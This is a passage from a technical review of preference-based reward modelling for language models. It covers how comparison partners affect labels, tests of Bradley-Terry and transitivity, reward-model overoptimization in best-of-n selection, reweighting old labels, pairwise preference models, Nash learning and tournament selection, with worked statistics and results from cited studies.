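These weights make the estimate noisy, so Schweisthal and colleagues combine them with a model that predicts the labels, which can be a Bradley-Terry fit. The estimate starts from the model's predictions, and the weighted labels correct the errors in those predictions. If the weights are right, the estimate converges to the true win rate even if Bradley-Terry is false.

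The method is simplest when ρ is the distribution that supplied the second responses in the log. For any other ρ, each label needs a weight equal to the probability of the second response under ρ divided by its probability in the log. Developers who use a model through an API usually cannot calculate this weight. If the log contains no responses like those of the intended opponent, no weighting can recover the missing information. The method also fails if the two responses were not drawn independently, as when best-of-N pair construction takes both from the same batch.

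The choice of ρ can therefore reverse a decision about N. In the example where the policy produces A and B equally often, an accurate estimate of W_N would favour a large N if ρ is the training mix, but N = 1 if ρ always produces S.

Schweisthal and colleagues describe the preference version in an appendix, but their experiments test a version for ordinary rewards. They use GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. At N = 256, the weights are so uneven that 3,973 logged prompts provide about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. Measuring the win rate of best-of-N selection against a strong opponent would probably require many labels when N is large.

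### Overoptimization with a single true reward

A score that rises while quality falls is the usual sign of *overoptimization*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established the standard way to study it. A large "gold" reward model replaces human labellers, and a smaller proxy model learns from its labels. The researchers then track the gold score as they optimise harder against the proxy. With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score eventually falls. This happens even though the gold model gives each response a single score, so that its labels cannot depend on the partner. Overoptimization alone is therefore not evidence of partner dependence.

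A small error among the best responses is enough to make best-of-n selection worse as n grows. Suppose that a reward model reverses the order of the top 2/17 of responses (about 12%) and ranks all the others correctly. It misorders a pair only if both responses are in the top group, so it orders about 98.6% of random pairs correctly. But best-of-16 now returns a response with an average true quantile of 0.91 instead of 0.94. Increasing n beyond about 20 lowers this average towards 0.88.

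*Chasing the Tail* analyses the same kind of error in reinforcement learning. When the proxy reverses the order of the top responses, the win rate looks acceptable at first and then falls sharply as the policy moves further from its starting point. When the proxy ranks the top 10% correctly but scores the rest wrongly, the win rate soon approaches the best possible value.

In recent GSM8K experiments, for example, Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 responses to each problem from three language models and selected among them with two reward models, OASST and the newer Skywork. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a single draw to N = 256.

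| Language model | Selected by OASST | Selected by Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +23.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | +15.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | +3.11 |

With OASST, the average score of the selected response kept rising with N even where accuracy fell. Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the other answers available, so the target did not change between training and deployment. OASST scores mathematics less accurately than Skywork does. Its training labels may have depended on the comparison partner, but the experiment doesn't show whether they did.

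For Qwen3.5-4B with OASST, N = 1 is best on average, but choosing the N with the highest estimated accuracy was harmful in 73% of runs. Schweisthal and colleagues reduced this to 14% by keeping N at 1 unless a lower confidence bound showed an improvement.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes one long answer, with many steps of mathematical reasoning, that scored higher than 99.8% of all responses even though its final answer was wrong and it ignored the required format. If each draw has a 0.2% chance of scoring that high, such a response appears in 3% of batches of 16 and 40% of batches of 256. Larger batches make selection much more likely to encounter the error, though they don't make the error itself worse.

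With a single true reward, more data should eventually fix these errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how quickly. They treat the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and suppose that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the labels reveal nothing about the others. Even a perfect choice among the relevant ones improves the average reward by at most

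σ √(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

A second limit is σ √(2K), where K is the KL divergence from the sampling policy. For best-of-n, K is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for n = 16 and 4.5 for n = 256. Since K grows with log n, the useful n grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. With a larger n, a developer risks selecting responses that exploit the proxy's errors.

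Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. A gain proportional to the square root of log M fitted the results with an R² between 97% and 99%. At this rate, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about a quarter, but the gain keeps growing because every label helps to estimate the same reward. In the example with A and B, however, more labels from the training mix would only make the developer more confident in returning A.

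### Accuracy on strong pairs

Because the best candidates are strong and similar, a reward model's accuracy on such pairs matters more than its overall accuracy. *Chasing the Tail* measured this accuracy for rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model applies to one response at a time. On 1,000 prompts, the paper compared rubric scores with the verdicts of GPT-4.1, which saw both responses. Some pairs came from the base model Qwen3-8B-Base and others from its stronger counterpart, Qwen3-8B.

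| Rubric | Agreement on weak pairs | Agreement on strong pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 66.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined using four pairs of excellent responses | 68.9% | 49.2% |

Ties counted as errors, which probably explains how agreement could fall below 50%. Refining the rubric raised agreement by nine points on strong pairs and by less than three on weak ones. The refined rubric still scores each response on its own, so at least part of the original gap was ordinary error that a better score could remove. The remaining gap could come from ties, noise in close verdicts or partner dependence in GPT-4.1's judgements.

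*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) similarly found that, on open-ended questions with many good answers, the scores of reward models and language-model judges correlated much less with human ratings when the responses were of similar quality. The paper suggests that models learn mostly from pairs with clearer differences. This fits the earlier result that a linear reward fit gives little weight to pairs with similar features. But the correlation would fall even with a perfectly specified Bradley-Terry model, because noise accounts for more of the variation when the true differences are small. The correlation also fell when people rated each response separately, so a partner's influence on human judgments cannot be the whole explanation.

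*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) points out that reward models often give different scores to equally good responses, even though the best models agree with the labels on 94% of RewardBench and 84% of its harder successor. In best-of-n, choosing arbitrarily between two equally good responses does no harm, but responses that are equally good on average can still differ against each partner, as A and B do when 60% of the partners are weak.

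Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results fairly well. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used many reward models to select responses for a range of tasks and found a correlation of 0.87 between their benchmark scores and the average performance of the selected responses. Scores on the benchmark's mathematics questions predicted performance on mathematics and coding especially well. The correlation was weaker for IFEval, which tests whether a response follows precise instructions, and for PopQA, which tests factual knowledge.

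*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compared three ways of training a reward model on labels from a weaker model. ANCHOR had the highest accuracy on pairs and was also the best at picking the top response out of four, by about two percentage points. It kept its lead when the training data came from a different preference dataset.

Neither study tests what happens when the better response depends on the partner. Most tasks in *RewardBench 2* have answers that are right or wrong on their own, and picking the top response out of four assumes that one of them is best whatever it is compared with. When that is true, a more accurate reward model should usually select better responses.

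### Training on fresh pairs

If old training pairs are the problem, new pairs from the current policy should help. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they used the latest policy to generate pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, labelled the pairs with a gold reward model, trained a new proxy reward model, and optimised a policy against it.

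The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, though most methods improved little after the third. Strong enough optimisation drove the gold score below zero after one round, but the score stayed positive under equally strong optimisation after four, even when the researchers trained the proxy only on the newest pairs. That proxy had no more data than the first-round proxy, so using newer pairs must have helped. Training on pairs from all rounds worked best.

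The benefit probably arose because the small proxies, with 70 or 160 million parameters, had to extrapolate less. A network too small to represent the gold reward may also have fitted a different approximation to it once the training responses changed. Matching partner-dependent labels to their new partners cannot explain the benefit, because the gold model's labels do not depend on the partner.

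*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* analyses this change of approximation. It assumes that labellers follow Bradley-Terry with a true reward that the network cannot represent. With unlimited labels, the network converges to the best approximation for responses from the starting policy, which is generally not the best one for responses from the current policy. The estimand therefore changes with the policy, even though the labels don't depend on the partner. The researchers kept the old labels but gave more weight to pairs that the current policy was more likely to produce. This improved the final policy on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

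The weaker results that *Chasing the Tail* reports for pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro may be closer to ordinary error. The researchers used only 5,000 such pairs, while the paper notes that other developers have succeeded with up to 20 million high-quality samples from other models. This suggests that the smaller dataset was part of the problem.

The advice to keep old pairs may not hold when labels depend on the partner. Suppose a developer collects the same number of comparisons in each of four rounds, and the share with weak partners falls from 80% to 60%, 40% and then 20%. A fit to only the newest pairs would rank B above A from the third round, when the weak share drops below 60%. If all the pairs are pooled, the weak share is still 60% after three rounds, so A and B tie, and B ranks first only after the fourth. Old pairs are simply extra data when all the labels reflect one reward, as Wolf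 and colleagues' do, but when labels depend on the partner, old pairs also pull the scores back towards partners that the policy no longer faces.

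## Testing for partner dependence and fitting for a chosen set of partners

A developer can test for partner dependence by having labellers compare each of two responses with each of two partners. If the labels depend on the partner, the developer has to decide which partners the scores should describe, then fit a model or select responses accordingly.

### Comparing two responses with two partners

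Under Bradley-Terry, the effect of A over B is the same with partner W as with partner S, so

[m(A,W) − m(B,W)] − [m(A,S) − m(B,S)] = 0.

All four scores cancel, so the developer can check this equation without fitting a model. In the running example with a weak partner W and a strong partner S, the left side is 0.81 + 0.65 = 1.46.

In *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023) write the same constraint in terms of win probabilities. If Bradley-Terry holds, how often A beats B can be predicted from how often each beats a third "bridge" player, and every bridge gives the same prediction. In the example, using W as the bridge gives a 69% chance that A beats B, and using S gives 34%. Spearing and colleagues measure a pair's departure from the model as the difference between its log-odds and the log-odds under Bradley-Terry.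 Okahara and colleagues object that the same departures distort the fitted scores that serve as the baseline. The four-comparison test avoids this problem because it has no fitted baseline.

With 100 labels per pair, the variance formula 1 / (n p (1 − p)) gives 0.111, 0.063, 0.048 and 0.040 for the four log-odds in the example. These sum to 0.262, so the standard error is about 0.51. The violation of 1.46 is 2.85 standard errors from zero, and a result at least that far from zero would occur about 0.4% of the time if there were no violation. An experiment of this size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a violation of 1.46 at the 5% level. The developer would need about 820 labels per pair to have the same chance of detecting a violation of 0.5 at similar win probabilities. Very weak partners are a poor choice for the test because they add too much variance. If A beat W 99% of the time,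 that pair alone would contribute a variance of 1.01, almost four times the total above.

The developer should assign labellers to the four pairs at random, because otherwise a difference between groups of labellers could look like an effect of the partner. The developer should also keep the order of the two responses fixed. A significant result could come from disagreement between labellers or careless labelling as easily as from an error that only some partners expose.

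### Why one label per pair is not enough

With one label per pair, every observed win rate is 0 or 1 and every estimated log-odds is infinite. Smoothing the estimates would not help, because it could not distinguish two different cases. In the first, all the responses are equally good, so Bradley-Terry holds and each label is a fair coin toss. In the second, all labellers agree about every pair, but a separate coin toss for each pair decided in advance which response they prefer, so their preferences contain many cycles. The developer sees a list of independent coin tosses in both cases, so no test can tell them apart. A second label for each pair would match the original half the time in the first case and always in the second.

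Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, prove a related result for two groups of labellers. If each group judges each pair at most once, no test can reliably tell whether the groups have the same win probabilities, unless the analyst assumes something about how those probabilities are related.

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, construct a test that needs only a few labels per pair because it combines evidence from all the pairs. For each pair, it estimates the squared difference between the true win probability p and a Bradley-Terry probability. This requires an estimate of p², the probability that two independent labels both favour the same given response. Two labels are enough for this, and the test excludes pairs with only one. With n responses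 and k labels for every pair, the smallest typical error in win probability that the test can detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). Adding responses therefore reduces the number of labels needed per pair, though the number of pairs grows roughly with n². A rejection shows that the labels depart from Bradley-Terry somewhere, but doesn't identify which pairs are responsible.

Makur and Singh also point out that no test can check pairs that labellers never compared. When each response appears in only one pair, the developer has to pool similar responses. One way is to add a term to the reward model that lets a feature's effect differ between weak and strong partners, then test whether that term is zero. But a reward that is not linear in the feature can also produce such a difference, as in the earlier example with detail, so the pooled test checks Bradley-Terry and the chosen features together.

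### What tests of transitivity can miss

*Weak stochastic transitivity* requires only that the majority preferences form a consistent order, possibly with ties. Most tests take it as the null hypothesis, so a failure to reject it may only mean that there are too few labels. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead tests the null hypothesis that weak stochastic transitivity fails, so a rejection is positive evidence for a consistent order.

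Three responses i, j and k form a cycle if the win rates of i over j, j over k and k over i are all on the same side of 50%. For each triple, the test calculates how much the data would have to change to put all three win rates above 50%, or all three below, and keeps the smaller total. Each win rate that has to move adds 2n times its KL divergence from 50%, where n is the number of labels per pair. The test statistic is the smallest total over all triples. At the 5% level, the test rejects the hypothesis that some triple forms a cycle if the statistic exceeds about 4.23, however many responses there are.

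Suppose that A beats B 60% of the time in the running example and S beats W 90% of the time. The majority preferences then give the order S, A, B, W. The triple closest to a cycle is A, B and S, because S beats B only 55% of the time. If the observed win rates equal the true ones, the statistic is 0.010n, so the test needs more than 420 labels for each of the six pairs to confirm weak stochastic transitivity. With 1,000 labels per pair, the statistic is about 10 and the test confirms it. But the effect of A over B still has opposite signs with W and S as partners, and the fitted order of A and B depends on how often each partner appears.

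A test of strong stochastic transitivity could detect the violation in this example. Such a test is enough for a developer who needs only the order of the scores and compares all responses with the same partners. A developer who also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, as in reinforcement learning, needs to test Bradley-Terry itself, because the choice of partners can change those sizes even when strong stochastic transitivity holds. Toyoda's method cannot yet confirm strong stochastic transitivity or handle datasets in which some pairs have few or no labels. Okahara and colleagues fit a single Bayesian model that gives the probability that the preferences satisfy each form of transitivity.

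Testing becomes much harder if labellers choose from sets larger than pairs. Bradley-Terry then extends to a model that satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that the relative chances of choosing two items do not depend on what else is on offer. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, prove that the number of labels needed for a reliable test grows at least in proportion to the square root of the sum of the sizes of all the sets the test covers. For 20 responses, that square root is about 19 if labellers see only pairs and about 3,200 if they might see any subset.

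### Testing a rule for grouping partners

A developer may want to know whether a simple exposure mapping, such as sorting partners into weak and strong, captures everything about the partner that affects the label. *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (Gao, Harshaw and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test can settle this kind of question in general from a single run of an experiment. For any test, the worst-case probability of rejecting a correct mapping and the worst-case probability of accepting a wrong one add up to at least one. By this measure, no test does better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random. The result holds for any sample size, even if the mapping is as wrong as it could be.

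The proof resembles the coin-toss argument above. In its simplest case, the null hypothesis is that the treatment has no effect, and a coin toss fixes each person's outcome at +1 or −1. Under the alternative, a coin toss fixes each person's outcome without the treatment, and the treatment reverses it. The researcher sees each person either with the treatment or without it, not both, so the data are independent coin tosses under both hypotheses.

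Repeated labels partly solve this problem by letting a developer estimate the win probability for each pair. To check the weak-or-strong grouping, the developer can run the four-comparison test with two weak partners. A violation would show that the weak class is too broad. But the developer still can't learn how an individual labeller, who judges a pair once, would have judged the same response with another partner.

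Gao and colleagues recommend testing for a specific kind of departure, and they construct a reliable test for one in which outcomes change linearly with the share of a person's neighbours who are treated. *Learning and Testing Exposure Mappings of Interference using Graph Convolutional Autoencoder* (2026) instead learns a richer summary of the exposure, then tests whether it still predicts outcomes after accounting for the simpler mapping. This method relies on extra assumptions, including enough overlap between different exposures in the data. A comparable test for preference data might check whether a partner's length still changes the effect of A over B among partners of similar strength.

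### Labels from a declared panel

The most direct correction is to collect new labels against a *panel*, a list of partners with a stated weight for each. For example, a developer who wants to beat a competitor's model could use a sample of that model's answers as the panel. If labellers compare every response only with partners drawn from the panel, the fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the panel. With a panel of 20% W and 80% S, the average win rate is 42% for A and 52% for B.

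*A General Exposure-Mapping-Agnostic Framework for Causal Inference under Interference* (He and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) follows the same approach for experiments on people who influence one another. It defines an effect by the two distributions of treatments being compared, without specifying which features of other people's treatments matter. Its estimators stay unbiased as long as the researchers know who might influence whom. This condition is easy to meet for a preference label, since each response has only one partner.

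The main drawback is the need for new labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between win rates of 42% and 52%, the developer would need about 390 labels for each response. A reward model can pool similar responses, so it needs fewer labels for each one. The panel should not be too strong, because if two responses beat its members only 2% and 3% of the time, detecting the difference would take about 3,800 labels for each response. If the panel has only a few partners, their peculiarities also affect every score. Any panel becomes out of date when the policy or its competitors change.

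### Reweighting old labels

Reweighting adapts existing labels to new partners. The developer multiplies each record's log-likelihood by

probability of the partner in deployment / probability of the partner in training.

This weighting changes each pair's share of the comparisons without changing its win probability, so with unlimited data the fit converges to the scores it would have reached with the deployment partners. To move from 80% weak partners to 20%, the developer gives each comparison with W a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and each comparison with S a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The fitted gap between A and B then changes from +0.34 to −0.47.

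Uneven weights make the estimate noisier. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. As a fraction of the original sample, it is

1 / (0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4²) = 1 / 3.25 = 31%.

So 10,000 old labels provide about as much information as 3,100 new ones collected with the chosen partners. If both responses in each pair come from the pool whose mix is changing, their weights multiply and the effective sample falls to 9.5% of the labels. If only 1% of the training partners are strong, it falls to 1.6% even when the weights apply to only one response in each pair.

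Reweighting fails completely if the training data contain no strong partners. A simple check is whether the average weight is close to 1. In this case, every comparison has a weight of 0.2. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 would hide the problem.

The developer also needs to know the probabilities in the ratio. In practice, the developer usually weights classes of partners, which works only if the partners within each class affect labels in the same way or the mix within each class is the same in training and deployment.

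### Averaging estimated win probabilities

Another approach is to estimate the win probability of every pair first, as Frauen and colleagues do, and choose how to average later. Besides the log-odds scores described earlier, they allow any smooth function that turns a table of win probabilities into scores, then average these scores over prompts. They call the results generalized average ranking scores. One option is the Borda score. Another is rank centrality, which imagines a rater who keeps switching between items according to the preference probabilities and scores each item by how much time the rater spends on it. A developer with a chosen partner distribution ν can use

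V(i) = sum over k of ν(k) p(i,k).

The simplest method trains a classifier to predict the labels and inserts its predictions into the formula, but any errors in the predictions then carry over into the scores. Frauen and colleagues correct for this with the labels themselves. In the formula for V(i), their method replaces each p(i,k) with the prediction for that prompt, plus

(label − prediction) / (probability that the developer labelled this pair)

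if the pair has a label. If the classifier overestimates how often i beats k, the labels are lower than predicted on average and the correction is negative. Dividing by the labelling probability gives rare pairs enough weight. The method makes each prediction with a classifier trained on other data, so overfitting does not hide the errors.

The correction was tested on synthetic data with known true scores. The table shows the results with 1,000 samples. Coverage is how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true scores.

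| Score | Error, predictions only | Error, corrected | Coverage, predictions only | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.38 | 0.15 | 17% | 94% |
| Bradley-Terry (equal-weight log-odds) | 0.62 | 0.25 | 9% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | 0.52 | 0.27 | 12% | 91% |

With 3,000 samples, the corrected errors were still at most about half as large as the uncorrected ones, and the uncorrected intervals were no better. In a separate experiment, an estimator that assumed Bradley-Terry was the most accurate when the assumption held, but the corrected estimator that did not assume it was more accurate when the assumption failed.

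The framework can also be used to choose which pairs to label. For V(i), the best labelling probability is proportional to ν(k) √(p(1 − p)) if all labels cost the same. If 20% of partners in deployment are weak, about 85% of the labels in the running example should involve S. In Frauen and colleagues' simulations, this strategy reduced the average squared error by 4% to 15% compared with random labelling, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped for all three scores. Choosing the right score probably matters more than optimising which pairs to label.

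Frauen and colleagues also applied their method to 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with votes on 20 models. All three scores gave rankings broadly similar to a published one, with the Bradley-Terry scores differing most. Without the correction, the confidence intervals had almost zero width.

These scores are for language models, each of which appears in many comparisons. A developer who wants to score individual responses has to predict p(i,k) for texts that no labeller has seen. The correction can't fix errors for pairs that could not have been labelled, and it becomes unstable for pairs that are rarely labelled. It also assumes that, given the prompt, whether a pair has a label is unrelated to what the label would be.

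### Models of the pair

A *pairwise preference model* takes a prompt and two responses and predicts which response labellers would prefer. The usual design gives both responses to one language model, which can learn that a mistake in C is visible beside B but not beside A. However, the prediction can change when the responses swap places. Comparing all pairs of 16 candidates also takes 120 runs of the model, or 240 if each pair is run in both orders.

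The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduced, needs only one run per response. It represents each response as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates the log-odds for a pair from the two embeddings. In the smallest version, response i has two numbers, a(i) and b(i), and

m(i,j) = a(i) b(j) − b(i) a(j).

If b is 1 for every response, the log-odds are a(i) − a(j), as in Bradley-Terry. But the model can also represent cycles. For example, if three responses have embeddings of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or about 70% of the time. With enough numbers per response, the model can reproduce any table of log-odds. On a dataset of cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues found that the model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did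 no better than chance. Their model also did better than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench.

A model can fit the labelled pairs perfectly and still be wrong about other pairs. The two-number version can match all four log-odds in the running example, but its formula then makes the log-odds of B over A equal 0.73 divided by the log-odds of S over W. If S beats W 90% of the time, the model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although no labeller has compared A with B. A larger embedding removes this link, but then the four labelled pairs provide no information about how A compares with B.

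*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* identifies another weakness. In the two-number version, the three arrows add up to zero, so the log-odds of any fourth response against them must also add up to zero. No response can beat all three. Larger embeddings can represent such a response, but for any fixed size there are more complicated cycles for which they can't. The paper's Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model therefore adds a separate score for each response:

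m(i,j) = r(i) − r(j) + cyclic part.

A response that beats every member of a cycle can simply have a high score. The model outperformed both Bradley-Terry and the General Preference Model on RewardBench 2, with a gain of 1.23% for the small language model Gemma-2B-it. This is weak evidence of partner dependence, because a more flexible model can gain accuracy for other reasons.

Splitting the preferences into a score r(i) and a cyclic part requires a partner distribution. The theory behind the model defines the cyclic part as the part that averages to zero over partners spread uniformly across the embedding space, so r(i) is the average log-odds of i against those partners, up to a constant. With a different distribution, the same preferences would give different scores.

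Spearing and colleagues encounter the same issue in their model of sports results, which adds an interaction for each pair to the difference in scores. They set every interaction with one reference team to zero because the data cannot determine all the scores and interactions together. Each team's score is then its log-odds of beating the reference team. They also let many teams share a score and many pairs share an interaction. Their model predicted American League baseball results better than Bradley-Terry in all nine seasons they studied, but its scores still depend on the choice of reference team.

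### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback trains directly on pairwise preferences. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time, so the developer doesn't choose a partner distribution.

Without the KL penalty, Nash learning returns A in Xing's example of three proofs, because A usually beats both of the others. In the earlier 70% cycle, it returns each response a third of the time.

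This protects the developer against the worst opponent, which may not be the one the developer faces. If a competitor always returns proof C, B would beat it 88% of the time and A only 60%. Nash learning also requires win probabilities for responses that the policy discovers during training, so the pairwise model must be accurate on pairs unlike those it was trained on.

### Choosing one response from a tournament

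A developer can also use a pairwise model or a language-model judge at deployment, by drawing several candidates and holding a tournament between them. Each candidate's partners are then the other candidates in its batch, which suits a developer who wants the returned response to beat those alternatives. But the developer still needs a rule for choosing a winner from the table of win probabilities. The next table shows the choice under each of four rules in the two examples, assuming the win probabilities are known.

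| Rule | Comparisons for 16 candidates | Choice among the three proofs | Choice in the 70% cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average win rate | 120 | B | Three-way tie |
| Most rivals beaten by a majority | 120 | A | Three-way tie |
| Knockout, with majority verdicts | 15 | A | The response that skips the first round |
| Nash mixture | 120 | A | Each a third of the time |

Under the average win rate, the choice between A and B also depends on how many copies of proof C the batch contains. A knockout needs few comparisons, but it is unreliable if a single noisy verdict decides each match. A response that beats every rival 60% of the time would win all four rounds of a 16-candidate knockout only 13% of the time.

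If the aim is to beat an outside opponent, candidates should be compared with samples of its answers instead of with one another. Comparing 16 candidates with four such answers takes 64 comparisons. The opponent's answers to the same prompt, or a good model of them, must be available at deployment.

### Choosing the partner distribution

The developer does not always need to specify the partner distribution precisely. In the running example, the order flips at 60% weak partners, so a developer who expects between 10% and 40% weak partners can choose B.

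When plausible partner distributions favour different responses, more labels won't settle which response to favour. If the developer wants to beat a particular competitor, the right partners are that competitor's responses, which the developer can sample. But many developers use comparisons to find out which answers are good for people who will see only one. In that case, no set of partners is the correct one, and the choice affects whose preferences count.

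In the college admissions chatbot example, suppose 80% of labellers prefer an answer that leaves out the Pell Grant, while the other 20% need an answer that includes it. Each labeller always picks the response they value more. In one panel of partners, the majority rank 10% of the partners between the two answers and the minority rank 30% between them. The answer with the grant then trails in average win rate by 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.02. A second panel has more partners that differ in what they tell low-income students, so the minority rank 50% between the two answers, while the majority still rank 10%. The answer with the grant now leads by 0.02. The labellers and their preferences are the same in both cases, so the developer who picks the panel also decides how much the minority's needs count.
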